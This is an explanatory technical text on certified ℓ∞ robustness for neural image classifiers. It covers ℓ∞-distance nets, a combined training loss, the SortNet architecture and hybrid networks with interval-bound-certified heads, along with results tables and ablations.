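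Brau and colleagues describe certified training with Lipschitz networks as two tasks: building a network with a known Lipschitz constant and training it to produce large margins. The relaxation interferes with the first task during the epochs when training can most increase the margins. Training still needs the relaxation, since the network certified only 7.02% of the images without it. One could start θ near 36 and lower it gradually as the Lipschitz bound falls. Zhang and colleagues chose a loss that needs no threshold in the early epochs.

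### The combined loss

Their loss for one image is

λ · CE(s · f(x), y) + min{max(1 − margin(x, y)/θ, 0), 1}.

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers:

CE(z, y) = log(Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)) − z_y.

The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the correct class's score rises relative to the others, however large the margin already is. An image therefore continues to affect training even when a large Lipschitz constant has inflated its margin. The cross-entropy loss also gives every class score a gradient, while the hinge loss gives one only to the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring incorrect class.

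The number s is a learned scale. An ℓ∞-distance net cannot enlarge its scores by enlarging the weights of its last layer, as an ordinary network can, and its scores stay close together. If the correct class leads each of nine rivals by 0.1, the cross-entropy is 2.21 without scaling, barely below the 2.30 for ten equal scores, and 0.06 with s = 50.

Zhang and colleagues start s at 1 and train it at one fifth of the normal learning rate, because s affects all outputs at once and large steps could make training unstable. The exact rate matters little as long as it is small.

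Rescaling a trained network's scores doesn't change its robustness, but the scale used during training affects which weights the optimizer finds. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in networks with Euclidean certificates, where researchers use the scale to trade accuracy against robustness.

The other term is a clipped hinge loss. It is 0 for margins above θ, rises linearly as the margin falls from θ to 0, and stays at 1 for all misclassified images, so those images get no gradient from it. Zhang and colleagues argue that the cross-entropy already handles them, and that an image still misclassified late in training has little chance of becoming robust. The clipped loss is also closer to certified accuracy, which counts all misclassified images equally.

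The weight λ shifts the emphasis from one term to the other. It stays at λ₀ while p = 8, falls exponentially to λ_end as p rises to 1000, and is zero once p is infinite. Adversarial training uses similar mixed losses, such as TRADES, but here the terms are mixed because the Lipschitz constant changes during training.

Zhang and colleagues chose θ, λ₀ and λ_end with a coarse search and took most other settings from the first paper:

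| Setting | Best θ, old loss | θ, new loss | λ₀ | λ_end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 32/255 | 20/255 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 80/255 | 48/255 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | 128/255 | 80/255 | 0.1 | 0.0002 |

For a new radius, it is worth searching a wide range of λ₀ values. When Zhang and colleagues reused the loss for SortNet in 2022, they set λ₀ roughly in inverse proportion to ε, at 0.2 for 8/255 and 1.0 for 2/255. They reasoned that the gradient of the hinge term is proportional to 1/θ, so a smaller threshold needs a larger λ to keep the loss terms balanced. The values in the table do not follow this rule, and at 2/255 λ₀ is a twentieth of the SortNet value.

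### What the new loss changed

The new loss improved certified accuracy at all three radii on CIFAR-10, as Zhang and colleagues report. All values are in per cent:

| ε | Clean, old | Clean, new | Certified, old | Certified, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 60.33 | 60.61 | 50.94 | 54.12 |
| 8/255 | 56.80 | 54.30 | 33.30 | 40.06 |
| 16/255 | 55.05 | 48.50 | 19.28 | 29.04 |

The new values are medians of eight runs. For ε = 2/255 and 16/255, Zhang and colleagues reran the old recipe with carefully tuned thresholds, so a poor choice of θ does not explain the gains there. On MNIST, certified accuracy rose only slightly, from 92.64% to 93.20% at ε = 0.3 and by about 0.2 points at ε = 0.1.

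The gain on CIFAR-10 grows with the radius, from 3.18 to 9.76 points, but so does the loss of clean accuracy. At the two larger radii, the new networks classify fewer images correctly but certify a larger share of those, 74% instead of 59% at 8/255 and 60% instead of 35% at 16/255. A user who cares mainly about unperturbed images might prefer the old network at 16/255.

The margins also changed as expected from the diagnosis. The threshold that gave the highest certified accuracy on the training images fell from 6ε to nearly 2ε, and that accuracy rose by ten points. However, the amplification at p = 8 barely changed, averaging 121.5. The new loss therefore allows training to succeed without making the relaxed network less sensitive.

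### Which parts of the loss matter

Zhang and colleagues compared five losses on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They tuned each one separately and took the median of five runs:

| Loss | Clean, % | Certified, % |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge, θ = 80/255 | 56.80 | 33.30 |
| Cross-entropy, s = 1 | 55.58 | 33.23 |
| Cross-entropy with a threshold, θ = 32/255 | 53.37 | 34.91 |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, λ fixed at 0.02 | 53.51 | 39.24 |
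| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, λ decaying from 0.1 | 54.30 | 40.06 |

Cross-entropy alone did no better than the hinge loss. When s = 1 and the scores are close together, it is nearly linear in the scores, so it pushes almost all images equally, regardless of ε. The old hinge loss had the same defect, which may explain why the results were so similar.

The threshold version subtracts θ from the correct score before computing the cross-entropy. Chiron and colleagues use this form of loss for Euclidean certificates and cite several recent papers that do the same. Here it added only 1.6 points. The networks in those papers need no ℓp relaxation, so using one loss throughout training may suit them better.

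Most of the improvement came from combining the cross-entropy with the clipped hinge loss. The comparison does not include cross-entropy with an unclipped hinge, so how much the clipping contributes is unknown.

Letting λ decay added another 0.82 points and made its value much easier to choose. With a fixed λ, the results were as follows, with standard deviations over five runs in brackets:

| Fixed λ | Certified, % | Clean, % |
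|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.005 | 37.03 (2.64) | 47.51 (5.03) |
| 0.01 | 38.05 (1.31) | 50.48 (1.83) |
| 0.02 | 39.24 (0.37) | 53.51 (0.40) |
| 0.05 | 38.82 (0.14) | 56.50 (0.25) |
| 0.1 | 37.67 (0.25) | 58.99 (0.35) |

A large λ favours clean accuracy over certificates, but a small one makes training unstable. At λ = 0.005, clean accuracy varied widely between runs. At λ = 0, the network never did better than chance, because the clipped hinge loss gives no gradient for misclassified images and most images are misclassified at the start.

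With a decaying λ, all 20 tested combinations of λ₀ and λ_end reached more than 39% certified accuracy, and half of them exceeded 39.75%. The threshold needs more care:

| θ | Certified, % |
|---|---|
| 3ε | 35.23 |
| 4ε | 38.47 |
| 5ε | 39.55 |
| 6ε | 40.06 |
| 7ε | 39.46 |
| 8ε | 39.05 |
| 9ε | 38.68 |
| 10ε | 38.31 |

Setting θ too low does more harm than setting it too high. Lowering it from 6ε to 3ε loses 4.83 points, while raising it to 9ε loses 1.38. The best threshold for test images is also well above the best one for training images. A likely reason is that new images tend to have smaller margins than training images, so training needs to target a larger margin than the certificate requires.

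### Failure on a dataset with 200 classes

The new loss did not work on TinyImageNet. For the SortNet paper, Zhang and colleagues trained an ℓ∞-distance net with it at ε = 1/255 for 1,000 epochs. They searched over five values of λ₀, five of λ_end and four of θ. The best network reached 12.57% clean, 11.09% PGD and 11.04% certified accuracy. The hybrid network from the first paper, which has a small conventional head, had reached 21.82% clean and 16.31% certified accuracy.

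Zhang and colleagues suggest that the method may not suit large datasets with very many classes. The network certified 88% of the images it classified correctly, but it classified too few correctly.

The clipping may have made this worse, because misclassified images stop influencing training as λ approaches zero. If training accuracy was close to the 12.57% test accuracy, most of the training images stopped having an influence in the later epochs.

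Besides having more classes than CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet has 500 training images per class instead of 5,000, and its images have four times as many pixels. The extra pixels raise the Lipschitz bound at p = 8 only from 568 to about 675.

The training settings may also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues began to raise p at epoch 20, which left about 40% as many training steps at p = 8 as on CIFAR-10. They also searched λ₀ only up to 1.0, although their own rule for SortNet would give a value between 1.6 and 2 at this radius. No experiment separates these possible causes, so the explanation based on the number of classes remains a hypothesis.

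### Symptoms, causes and remedies

The table covers the failures described here and those from the previous section that are easy to confuse with them.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of the weights change in an epoch | Exact ℓ∞ distance from the start | Start at p = 8 and raise p gradually |
| Almost no training image reaches θ | Hinge loss alone, with margins inflated at small p | Use the combined loss |
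| Lowering θ reduces certified accuracy even on training images | Hinge loss stops improving images too early | Use the combined loss, then try θ between 5ε and 8ε |
| Cross-entropy hardly falls although accuracy improves | Scores too close together | Multiply the scores by a learned s |
| Accuracy stays at chance level from the start | Clipped hinge loss without cross-entropy | Start with λ₀ of 0.05 or more |
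| Clean accuracy varies by several points between runs | λ too small early in training | Start higher and let λ decay |
| Clean accuracy is good but few images get a certificate | λ too large late in training | Let λ decay almost to zero |
| Weights barely move once p is large | Constant c in Adam too large | Set c to 10⁻¹⁰ or less |
| Deeper networks fit the training images worse | Random initial weights | Use identity initialization |
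| With many classes, clean accuracy is low but most correct predictions get a certificate | Not established | Try a wider search for λ₀ and more epochs at p = 8, or add a conventional head |

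## Using all the sorted values: SortNet

Even with the improved loss, an ℓ∞-distance neuron uses only the largest of the thousands of gaps it computes. Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed a unit that sorts the gaps and can give weight to all of them, and they named a network of these units SortNet. On CIFAR-10, SortNet's certified accuracy is about two percentage points higher than an ℓ∞-distance net's at a radius of 2/255. At 8/255, the gain is smaller than the usual difference between two training runs.

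### The unit and its Lipschitz constant

A SortNet unit has a bias vector b, as long as its input x, and a weight vector w of the same length. It adds b to x, applies an activation function σ to each entry, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and takes a weighted sum:

u(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ s₍ᵢ₎, with s = σ(x + b) and Σᵢ |wᵢ| ≤ 1,

where s₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th largest entry of s. The activation must be 1-Lipschitz. Each weight belongs to a rank, so w₁ multiplies whichever entry happens to be the largest. With w = (0, 1, 0), no bias and no activation, the unit outputs the median of three numbers. A single unit can also compute the median of 784 numbers, for which the two-layer ℓ∞-distance construction needed more than 10²³⁴ neurons.

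To see that the unit is 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞, suppose that no entry of x moves by more than t. Adding b does not affect the differences and σ does not enlarge them, so no entry of s moves by more than t either. Before the move, at least i entries were at least s₍ᵢ₎. After it, those same entries are at least s₍ᵢ₎ − t, so the new i-th largest value is too. Running the argument backwards shows that the new value is at most s₍ᵢ₎ + t. Every sorted value therefore moves by at most t, and the output moves by at most

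Σᵢ |wᵢ| · t ≤ t.

Entries can swap order without making the sorted values jump. If (0.5, 0.4) becomes (0.4, 0.5), each entry changes by 0.1, but the sorted list stays the same. As with ℓ∞-distance neurons, the bound also holds for layers and whole networks, so half the margin is again a certified radius.

### Two earlier networks as special cases

An ℓ∞-distance neuron is a SortNet unit that uses the absolute value as its activation and puts all its weight on the largest value. If b is the negative of the stored vector, the largest entry of |x + b| is the ℓ∞ distance between x and the stored vector. The SortNet unit lacks the neuron's additive bias, but the next layer's bias vectors can absorb it, and the last layer has a separate output bias.

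SortNet also contains GroupSort, which sorts only within groups. Suitable offsets keep the groups apart during a full sort. Zhang and colleagues give the example (1, 4, 3, 2, 5, 6) in their slides, which GroupSort with pairs turns into (4, 1, 3, 2, 6, 5). To get this from a full sort, subtract 10 from the second pair and 20 from the third:

- Shifted: (1, 4, −7, −8, −15, −14)
- Sorted: (4, 1, −7, −8, −14, −15)
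- Offsets added back: (4, 1, 3, 2, 6, 5)

The bias vector subtracts the offsets. Adding them back changes each weighted sum by a constant, which later biases can account for. Each row of GroupSort's next weight matrix serves as the weights w, since the absolute values of its entries already sum to at most 1. If every entry gets its own large offset, sorting keeps the original order and the unit computes an ordinary weighted sum, as GroupSort's first linear layer does. The inputs must be bounded so that the offsets can be large enough.

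Before SortNet, Cohen, Huster and Cohen (2019) had proved in *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* that three layers with full-layer sorting can approximate any Lipschitz function. SortNet differs by giving each unit its own bias vector, and therefore its own sorted order. One unit can use a large bias to put an input at the top of its list, while another can put the same input at the bottom and give it zero weight. In GroupSort, all units of the next layer receive the same sorted list, so moving an input for one unit moves it for the others.

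Sorting separately for each unit takes a lot of computation. A layer with 5,120 units and 5,120 inputs would have to sort 5,120 lists of 5,120 numbers for each image.

### Replacing the sort with a random mask

Zhang and colleagues avoid the sorting during training by fixing the weights. They use the absolute value as activation and set

wᵢ = (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), with 0 ≤ ρ < 1.

For d inputs these weights add up to 1 − ρᵈ, so the unit is 1-Lipschitz whatever its biases. Training adjusts only the biases. The number ρ sets how quickly the weights shrink:

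| ρ | Largest | Second | Third | All others together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.128 | 0.019 | 0.003 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.063 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

At ρ = 0 the unit is an ℓ∞-distance neuron. At ρ = 0.3, a typical choice, it technically uses all the sorted values, but the three largest have 97.3% of the weight.

If no entry of s is negative, the weighted sum equals the expected maximum of s after each entry is independently set to zero with probability ρ. The k-th largest entry is the maximum exactly when it is kept and the k − 1 larger ones are set to zero, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1), the weight wₖ. If every entry is set to zero, the maximum is 0 and adds nothing to the expected value. Equal entries can be ordered in any fixed way without changing the result.

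Take s = (3, 1, 2) and ρ = 0.5. The sorted list is (3, 2, 1), so the weighted sum is

0.5 · 3 + 0.25 · 2 + 0.125 · 1 = 2.125.

There are eight equally likely masks. The 3 survives in four of them, which gives a maximum of 3. In two masks the 3 disappears and the 2 survives, in one only the 1 survives, and in the last nothing does. The average is

(4 · 3 + 2 · 2 + 1 · 1 + 1 · 0)/8 = 17/8 = 2.125.

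The absolute value keeps the entries nonnegative, which is necessary because a zeroed entry still counts as 0 in the maximum and would exceed a negative one.

### What is random, and when

Each training step randomly masks a fraction of about ρ of the neurons in every hidden layer and updates the parameters of the smaller ℓ∞-distance net that remains. Zhang and colleagues compare this to dropout, a common method for reducing overfitting that also switches off random neurons. They never mask the pixels, so the first layer trains like that of an ordinary ℓ∞-distance net.

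The maximum still gives sparse gradients, so SortNet training keeps the ℓp relaxation from the earlier ℓ∞-distance papers. The masks may also help with the sparse gradients. At ρ = 0.3, the second-largest entry determines the exact maximum in 21% of the draws, while it never does so in an ℓ∞-distance neuron.

The masked network only approximates the final one. The identity above holds for a single layer with fixed inputs and an exact maximum, but the relaxation uses a finite p for most of training, and averaging over masks isn't exact across several masked layers. For example, if a unit's input is 1 under half of the masks and −1 under the other half, the average input is 0, but the average of its absolute value is 1.

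A GPU runs fastest when it applies the same instructions to many images at once. Zhang and colleagues therefore let groups of 32 images share a mask, so a batch of 512 images uses 16 masks. For each group, they collect the surviving inputs and compute only the neurons that survive the next layer's mask. Between two hidden layers, this multiplies the work by (1 − ρ)², which is 49% at ρ = 0.3. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 14.0 seconds on an RTX 3090, compared with 18.9 seconds for an ℓ∞-distance net. Giving each image its own mask gives almost the same test accuracy, so a simple implementation can skip the grouping.

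At test time there are no masks, and each unit takes the weighted sum of its ten largest entries. Leaving out the rest changes the sum by at most ρ¹⁰ times the largest entry, or about six millionths of that entry when ρ = 0.3. Dropping weights can only lower the sum of their absolute values, so the shortened network is still 1-Lipschitz and the certificate applies to it exactly, apart from floating-point rounding.

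The averages that each layer subtracts must also be constants. Zhang and colleagues compute them after training, with one pass of the complete network over the training images. They do not collect running averages because each training step uses a different part of the network. With these averages fixed, an image always gets the same scores and radius, so the certificate is deterministic, unlike that of randomized smoothing.

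Leaving the masks on at test time breaks the guarantee. The network with exact maxima is 1-Lipschitz for any one mask, but a margin computed under one mask does not certify a prediction made under another. This mistake can be detected by running the same image twice and checking whether the scores differ.

Finding the ten largest entries makes testing slower. Certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 8.00 seconds (0.8 milliseconds per image), compared with 1.73 seconds for an ℓ∞-distance net.

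### The training recipe

Plain SortNet, without a conventional head, has the same layers and number of parameters as the ℓ∞-distance nets. It has five layers for MNIST and six for CIFAR-10, with 5,120 neurons in each hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues reuse the combined loss, mean subtraction, gradual increase of p, Adam settings and batch size from their earlier papers. The learning rate starts at 0.02 and falls along a cosine curve. They draw all initial biases from a standard normal distribution and use neither identity initialization nor weight decay.

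| Setting | Epochs | p rises during epochs | θ | λ₀ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 1,500 | 100 to 1,450 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 1,500 | 100 to 1,450 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 3,000 | 200 to 2,950 | 16/255 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 3,000 | 200 to 2,950 | 48/255 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

λ_end is a hundredth of λ₀ in every setting. The recipe normalizes the images to unit variance, so anyone who reuses it has to convert the radius back to pixel units.

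SortNet's CIFAR-10 training schedule takes almost twelve hours at 14.0 seconds per epoch, compared with just under seven hours for the ℓ∞-distance net's 1,300 epochs.

### Choosing ρ

Zhang and colleagues varied ρ from 0 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, at both radii, for plain SortNet and for a version with a conventional head. They trained eight networks for each value. In all four cases, a value in the middle of the range gave the best certified accuracy. The best value was usually 0.3, and it often raised certified accuracy by more than five points over ρ = 0. A new project can reasonably start at 0.3, although Zhang and colleagues finally chose 0.15 for plain SortNet at 8/255.

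They conclude that the additional order statistics make SortNet a better architecture than the ℓ∞-distance net. The experiment shows that ρ matters under this recipe, but it probably overstates the advantage. An ℓ∞-distance net trained with its own recipe, which includes identity initialization, reaches 40.06% certified accuracy at 8/255. If the network with ρ = 0 was five points below the SortNet result there, its certified accuracy was only about 35%, so the SortNet recipe must work poorly for it. The long training schedule could be one reason, since Zhang and colleagues report that training the earlier ℓ∞-distance net for 3,000 epochs did not help and sometimes lowered its certified accuracy, possibly through overfitting.

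Raising ρ gives weight to more of the sorted values, but it also removes more neurons during training, so the gain could come from the new units, the dropout effect, or both. Training with the exact weighted sum and no masks could separate the two effects, but the 2022 paper does not include such a test.

A large ρ makes a unit less sensitive to any single input. If one input changes by t and the others stay fixed, the changes in the sorted values add up to at most t, and no weight exceeds 1 − ρ, so the output changes by at most (1 − ρ)t. At ρ = 0.3 this limit is 0.7t, whereas an ℓ∞-distance neuron's output can change by the full t. A wide network can compensate with duplicate neurons. If the four largest entries all come from neurons that compute the same thing, the unit's output changes by 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99.2%, of the change in those entries. But duplicates use up neurons, which may be part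 of the reason certified accuracy falls again at high values of ρ.

### How much SortNet gains over the ℓ∞-distance net

The comparison of certified accuracies in the 2022 paper favours SortNet, because the SortNet figures are the best of eight runs, while those that Zhang and colleagues reported for the ℓ∞-distance net are medians of eight. The paper's appendix lists all eight SortNet results, which allows a fairer comparison. All values are in per cent, and the last column is the standard deviation of the eight runs in points:

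| Setting | ℓ∞-distance net, median | SortNet, median | SortNet, best | SortNet, worst | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 97.95 | 98.07 | 98.14 | 97.93 | 0.07 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 93.20 | 93.38 | 93.40 | 93.19 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 54.12 | 56.22 | 56.67 | 55.97 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 40.06 | 40.08 | 40.39 | 39.29 | 0.35 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SortNet clearly does better. Its median is 2.10 points above that of the ℓ∞-distance net, and even its worst run is 1.85 points above that median. Median clean accuracy also rises, from 60.61% to 65.83%. Some of this may be due to the loss settings, since SortNet's much larger λ₀ favours clean accuracy, but the experiment with ρ, which kept λ₀ fixed, suggests that the settings don't explain all of it.

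The results show no evidence that SortNet improves certified accuracy at 8/255. The medians differ by 0.02 points, or two test images, and four of the eight SortNet runs fall below 40.06%. The 0.33-point advantage in the headline figures comes from comparing a best run with a median. Clean accuracy hardly changes either, with medians of 54.45% and 54.30%. With ρ = 0.15, the largest entry gets 85% of the weight, so performance close to that of an ℓ∞-distance net is unsurprising.

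The MNIST gains are small but fairly consistent. At 0.3, seven of the eight SortNet runs beat the ℓ∞-distance median, and the gap of 0.18 points is twice the standard deviation. The variation between ℓ∞-distance runs on MNIST is unknown, but if it is similar, randomness in training probably doesn't explain the gap. However, the gap is only 18 of the 10,000 test images, and an accuracy near 93% on that many images has a sampling error of about 0.25 points. Testing both networks on the same images cancels some of that error, but the gap could still be smaller or larger on new digits.

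SortNet's longer training does not explain its gain at 2/255. Zhang and colleagues also trained it for 1,800 epochs, which takes about as long as the ℓ∞-distance network's schedule, without retuning any other setting. Its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 56.05%, still almost two points higher than the ℓ∞-distance network's. At 8/255 it was 39.81%, slightly lower than the ℓ∞-distance network's.

### Learning the weights or ρ

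Zhang and colleagues left it to future work to learn the weights and to learn a separate ρ for each unit. No published work seems to do either.

A learned ρ would keep the certificate, because the weights sum to at most 1 for every ρ between 0 and 1. The difficulty is that training only sees masks of zeros and ones, which do not directly give a gradient for ρ. The weighted sum itself does. For the entries (3, 1, 2) it equals

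(1 − ρ)(3 + 2ρ + ρ²) = 3 − ρ − ρ² − ρ³,

and its derivative at ρ = 0.5 is −2.75. Training could use the ten largest entries, as testing does, and get this derivative directly. Each step would then take longer, and training would lose the masks along with any benefit they have against overfitting.

If the weights were learned freely, a single unit could compute functions that the fixed weights rule out, such as the median. However, training would have to keep the sum of the weights' absolute values at or below 1, as GroupSort does with its slow projection step. The mask method would also be unavailable, because it works only for geometric weights.

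Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023) later used SortNet to choose actions in video games, in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*. They kept ρ fixed and trained only the biases. Each output scores one action, so the margin certificate guarantees that small enough changes to the screen won't change the chosen action.

A network learning to play a game sees different screens as it improves, so the averages that each layer should subtract keep drifting, which does not happen in image classification. Nie and colleagues therefore first trained an ordinary network to play, recorded 100,000 screens with its choices, and trained SortNet to imitate those choices with a loss similar to the one for images. In four Atari games, the SortNet networks had certificates for at least 99.69% of their actions at 1/255. In the game RoadRunner, a ten-step PGD attack at 5/255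 reduced the ordinary network's score from 43,390 to 0, while SortNet scored 40,905 and the best earlier method scored 31,545. The scores under attack are not certified, and a stronger attack could lower them.

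## Adding a conventional head trained with interval bounds

The 1-Lipschitz constraint on ℓ∞-distance nets and SortNet is stricter than it needs to be for robustness on real images. In their first paper, Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the last ℓ∞-distance layer with a small conventional network, called the head, which has no Lipschitz constraint. The layers below it, called the feature extractor, remain 1-Lipschitz.

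The head uses the activation function tanh, which levels off towards −1 and 1, so the head can be steep in some places and flat in others. A tanh unit maps the input range [−0.5, 0.5] to [−0.46, 0.46], but it maps the equally wide range [2, 3] to only [0.964, 0.995]. Training can favor weights that put real images on the flat parts and class boundaries on the steep ones.

This argument concerns the solutions that training reaches, since the nearest-neighbour construction described earlier needs only the global constraint. In their follow-up, Zhang and colleagues use that construction to dispute an older view that good certificates need local Lipschitz constants.

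With the head added, half the margin is no longer a certified radius, because the head can magnify changes in its input. Certification therefore needs bound propagation again, but only through the head's two small layers. On CIFAR-10, the head has 512 tanh units and ten outputs, with about 2.6 million of the network's 123 million weights. Certifying all 10,000 test images took 8.01 seconds with SortNet as the extractor and 8.00 seconds with plain SortNet.

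### Carrying the box through the head

The procedure for an image x has four steps:

1. Run the extractor g once to get the features z = g(x).
2. Put an interval of zᵢ ± ε around each feature. Because g is 1-Lipschitz, the features of every allowed image lie in this box.
3. Use IBP to carry the box through the head.
4. Certify the prediction if the correct class beats every rival in the worst case.

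Suppose the features are z = (0.5, 0.2) and ε = 0.1. The head has two hidden units, a₁ = tanh(z₁ − z₂) and a₂ = tanh(z₁ + z₂), and its scores are a₂ + a₁ for class A and a₂ − a₁ for class B.

- z₁ − z₂ lies in [0.1, 0.5], so a₁ lies in [0.10, 0.46].
- z₁ + z₂ lies in [0.5, 0.9], so a₂ lies in [0.46, 0.72].

The lowest score for A is 0.46 + 0.10 = 0.56, and the highest for B is 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62, so comparing these two bounds gives no certificate. But subtracting B's score from A's cancels a₂ and leaves 2a₁, which is at least 0.20, so the prediction is safe.

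Zhang and colleagues get this tighter bound by subtracting the correct class's weights from each rival's weights in the last layer before applying IBP. Bounding the scores separately is still valid but certifies fewer images.

The extractor only has to run once per image, but the head needs a separate pass for each ε. A binary search over ε can find an image's certified radius, since the IBP bounds only widen as ε grows. If the inputs are normalized, the box's radius must be too, so it becomes ε/σ, where σ is the smallest standard deviation among the colour channels.

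### Where the certificate becomes loose

The box lets every feature move independently, which real features often cannot do. In the example, suppose both features come from one pixel with value 0.5, through neurons with stored values 0 and 0.3. Then z₁ = |0.5 − 0| = 0.5 and z₂ = |0.5 − 0.3| = 0.2, as before. As long as the pixel stays above 0.3, both features change by the same amount, so z₁ − z₂ stays at 0.3.

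IBP does not account for this. At ε = 0.2, its bounds allow z₁ to fall to 0.3 while z₂ rises to 0.4, so the certificate fails. IBP can certify only radii below 0.15. The true radius is 0.35, because the prediction does not change until the pixel falls from 0.5 to 0.15.

A real head adds up thousands of such features. A linear unit with weights wᵢ gets an interval of half-width ε Σ|wᵢ|, as if every feature moved by ε in the worst direction at once. In SortNet's version of the head, the initial weights are normally distributed and divided by √5,120, so Σ|wᵢ| is about 57. At ε = 8/255, the half-width is about 1.8, enough to move a tanh unit's output from −0.95 to 0.95. Training has to shrink these intervals, which helps explain why ε starts near zero.

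IBP also loses precision inside the head, as it does in any ordinary network. A tighter method could replace it there, and Zhang and colleagues suggest CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with linear ones. Such a method would still start from the same box, in which each feature varies independently.

### Training the extractor and the head together

The training loss in the first paper is

κ · CE(f(x), y) + (1 − κ) · CE(m̄, y),

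where f(x) contains the ordinary scores and CE is the cross-entropy. The entry m̄ⱼ is the IBP upper bound on class j's score minus the correct class's score, with m̄_y = 0. At κ = 0, training uses only the worst case.

The schedule for p has the same three phases as for the plain network. In the first phase, p stays at 8 while ε rises linearly from zero. After that, ε stays fixed.

| Dataset | Test ε | Training ε | κ | Epochs per phase |
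|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 50, 300, 50 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 50, 300, 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8.8/255 | 0 | 100, 650, 50 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 1.275/255 | 0 | 100, 350, 50 |

The extractor keeps the plain network's mean subtraction, identity initialization and ℓp weight decay, while the head gets ordinary ℓ2 weight decay with the same coefficient of 0.005. Earlier IBP training lowered κ gradually, but Zhang and colleagues kept it fixed and saw no instability. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 19.7 seconds with or without the head. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows clothing.

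While training uses the ℓp relaxation, an input perturbation of size ε may change a feature by more than ε. At p = 8, the Lipschitz bound for the five extractor layers is 3072^(1/8) × 5120^(4/8), or about 195, so a valid box around the features might need a radius of 195ε. The training loss still uses a box of radius ε, so its "worst case" becomes a true bound only when p is infinite.

### What the head gained in 2021

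The table compares plain ℓ∞-distance nets with hybrid networks, all trained with the 2021 recipes. Zhang and colleagues published the results for MNIST at 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255 later, in the SortNet paper. All values are in per cent:

| Setting | Clean, plain | Clean, hybrid | Certified, plain | Certified, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 98.66 | 98.86 | 97.73 | 97.60 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 98.54 | 98.56 | 92.64 | 93.09 |
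| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 87.91 | 87.91 | 77.48 | 79.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 60.33 | 65.62 | 50.94 | 51.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 56.80 | 50.80 | 33.30 | 35.42 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the hybrid gained 2.12 points of certified accuracy over the plain network and lost 6 points of clean accuracy. Under a 100-step PGD attack, the hybrid kept 36.51% accuracy, only 0.32 points more than the plain network's 36.19%. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so it is between 33.30% and 36.19% for the plain network and between 35.42% and 36.51% for the hybrid. These ranges overlap, so much of the certified gain may come from tighter certificates rather than greater robustness.

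The two networks also differ in both head and loss. The plain network used the hinge loss, which was largely independent of ε, while the hybrid used a worst-case loss at a specific ε. The new loss could account for some or all of the gain, and for the lower clean accuracy.

The hybrid also responded differently to the training measures. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Certified |
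|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three measures below | 37.68 | 28.72 | 27.76 |
| ℓp relaxation | 37.61 | 30.99 | 29.71 |
| Relaxation and identity initialization | 48.97 | 36.21 | 35.02 |
| Both, with ℓp weight decay | 50.80 | 37.06 | 35.42 |
| Both, with ordinary ℓ2 weight decay | 45.34 | 33.48 | 32.49 |

Without any of the measures, the hybrid certified 27.76% of the images, compared with 7.02% for the plain network. This is probably because the head's linear layer sends a gradient to all 5,120 features, so one image can change thousands of weights in the top extractor layer instead of two. The relaxation consequently adds only 1.95 points to the hybrid's result, compared with 25.54 to the plain network's.

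Identity initialization adds 5.31 points with the head, compared with 0.15 in the plain network. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference. Perhaps a stack of randomly initialized layers destroys information that the head needs, while identity-initialized layers pass the first layer's features to it.

A hybrid with five convolutional ℓ∞-distance layers, trained with the same settings, reached 34.30% certified accuracy at 8/255. That is about one percentage point lower than the fully connected hybrid, and the convolutional version needed 4.6 times as many operations.

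### When the head stopped helping on CIFAR-10

The combined loss from the follow-up raised the plain network's certified accuracy to 40.06% at 8/255, compared with the hybrid's 35.42%, and to 54.12% at 2/255, compared with 51.05%. Zhang and colleagues welcomed this partly because the head had made training and certification complicated again. They did not retrain the ℓ∞-distance hybrid with an improved loss, so the follow-up does not show whether a head could still help.

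The SortNet paper gives a fairer test. There, Zhang and colleagues trained the hybrid with a similar combined loss,

λ · CE(s · f(x), y) + max(1 − worst-case margin, 0),

where s is the learned scale from before and the second term applies only to images that the network classifies correctly. The worst-case margin comes from IBP. The loss has no threshold θ to tune, and λ falls from 1 to 0.01 in every setting. On CIFAR-10, ε rises to 1.1 times the test radius during the first 500 epochs. Since p starts to rise at epoch 200, the two schedules overlap, unlike in 2021.

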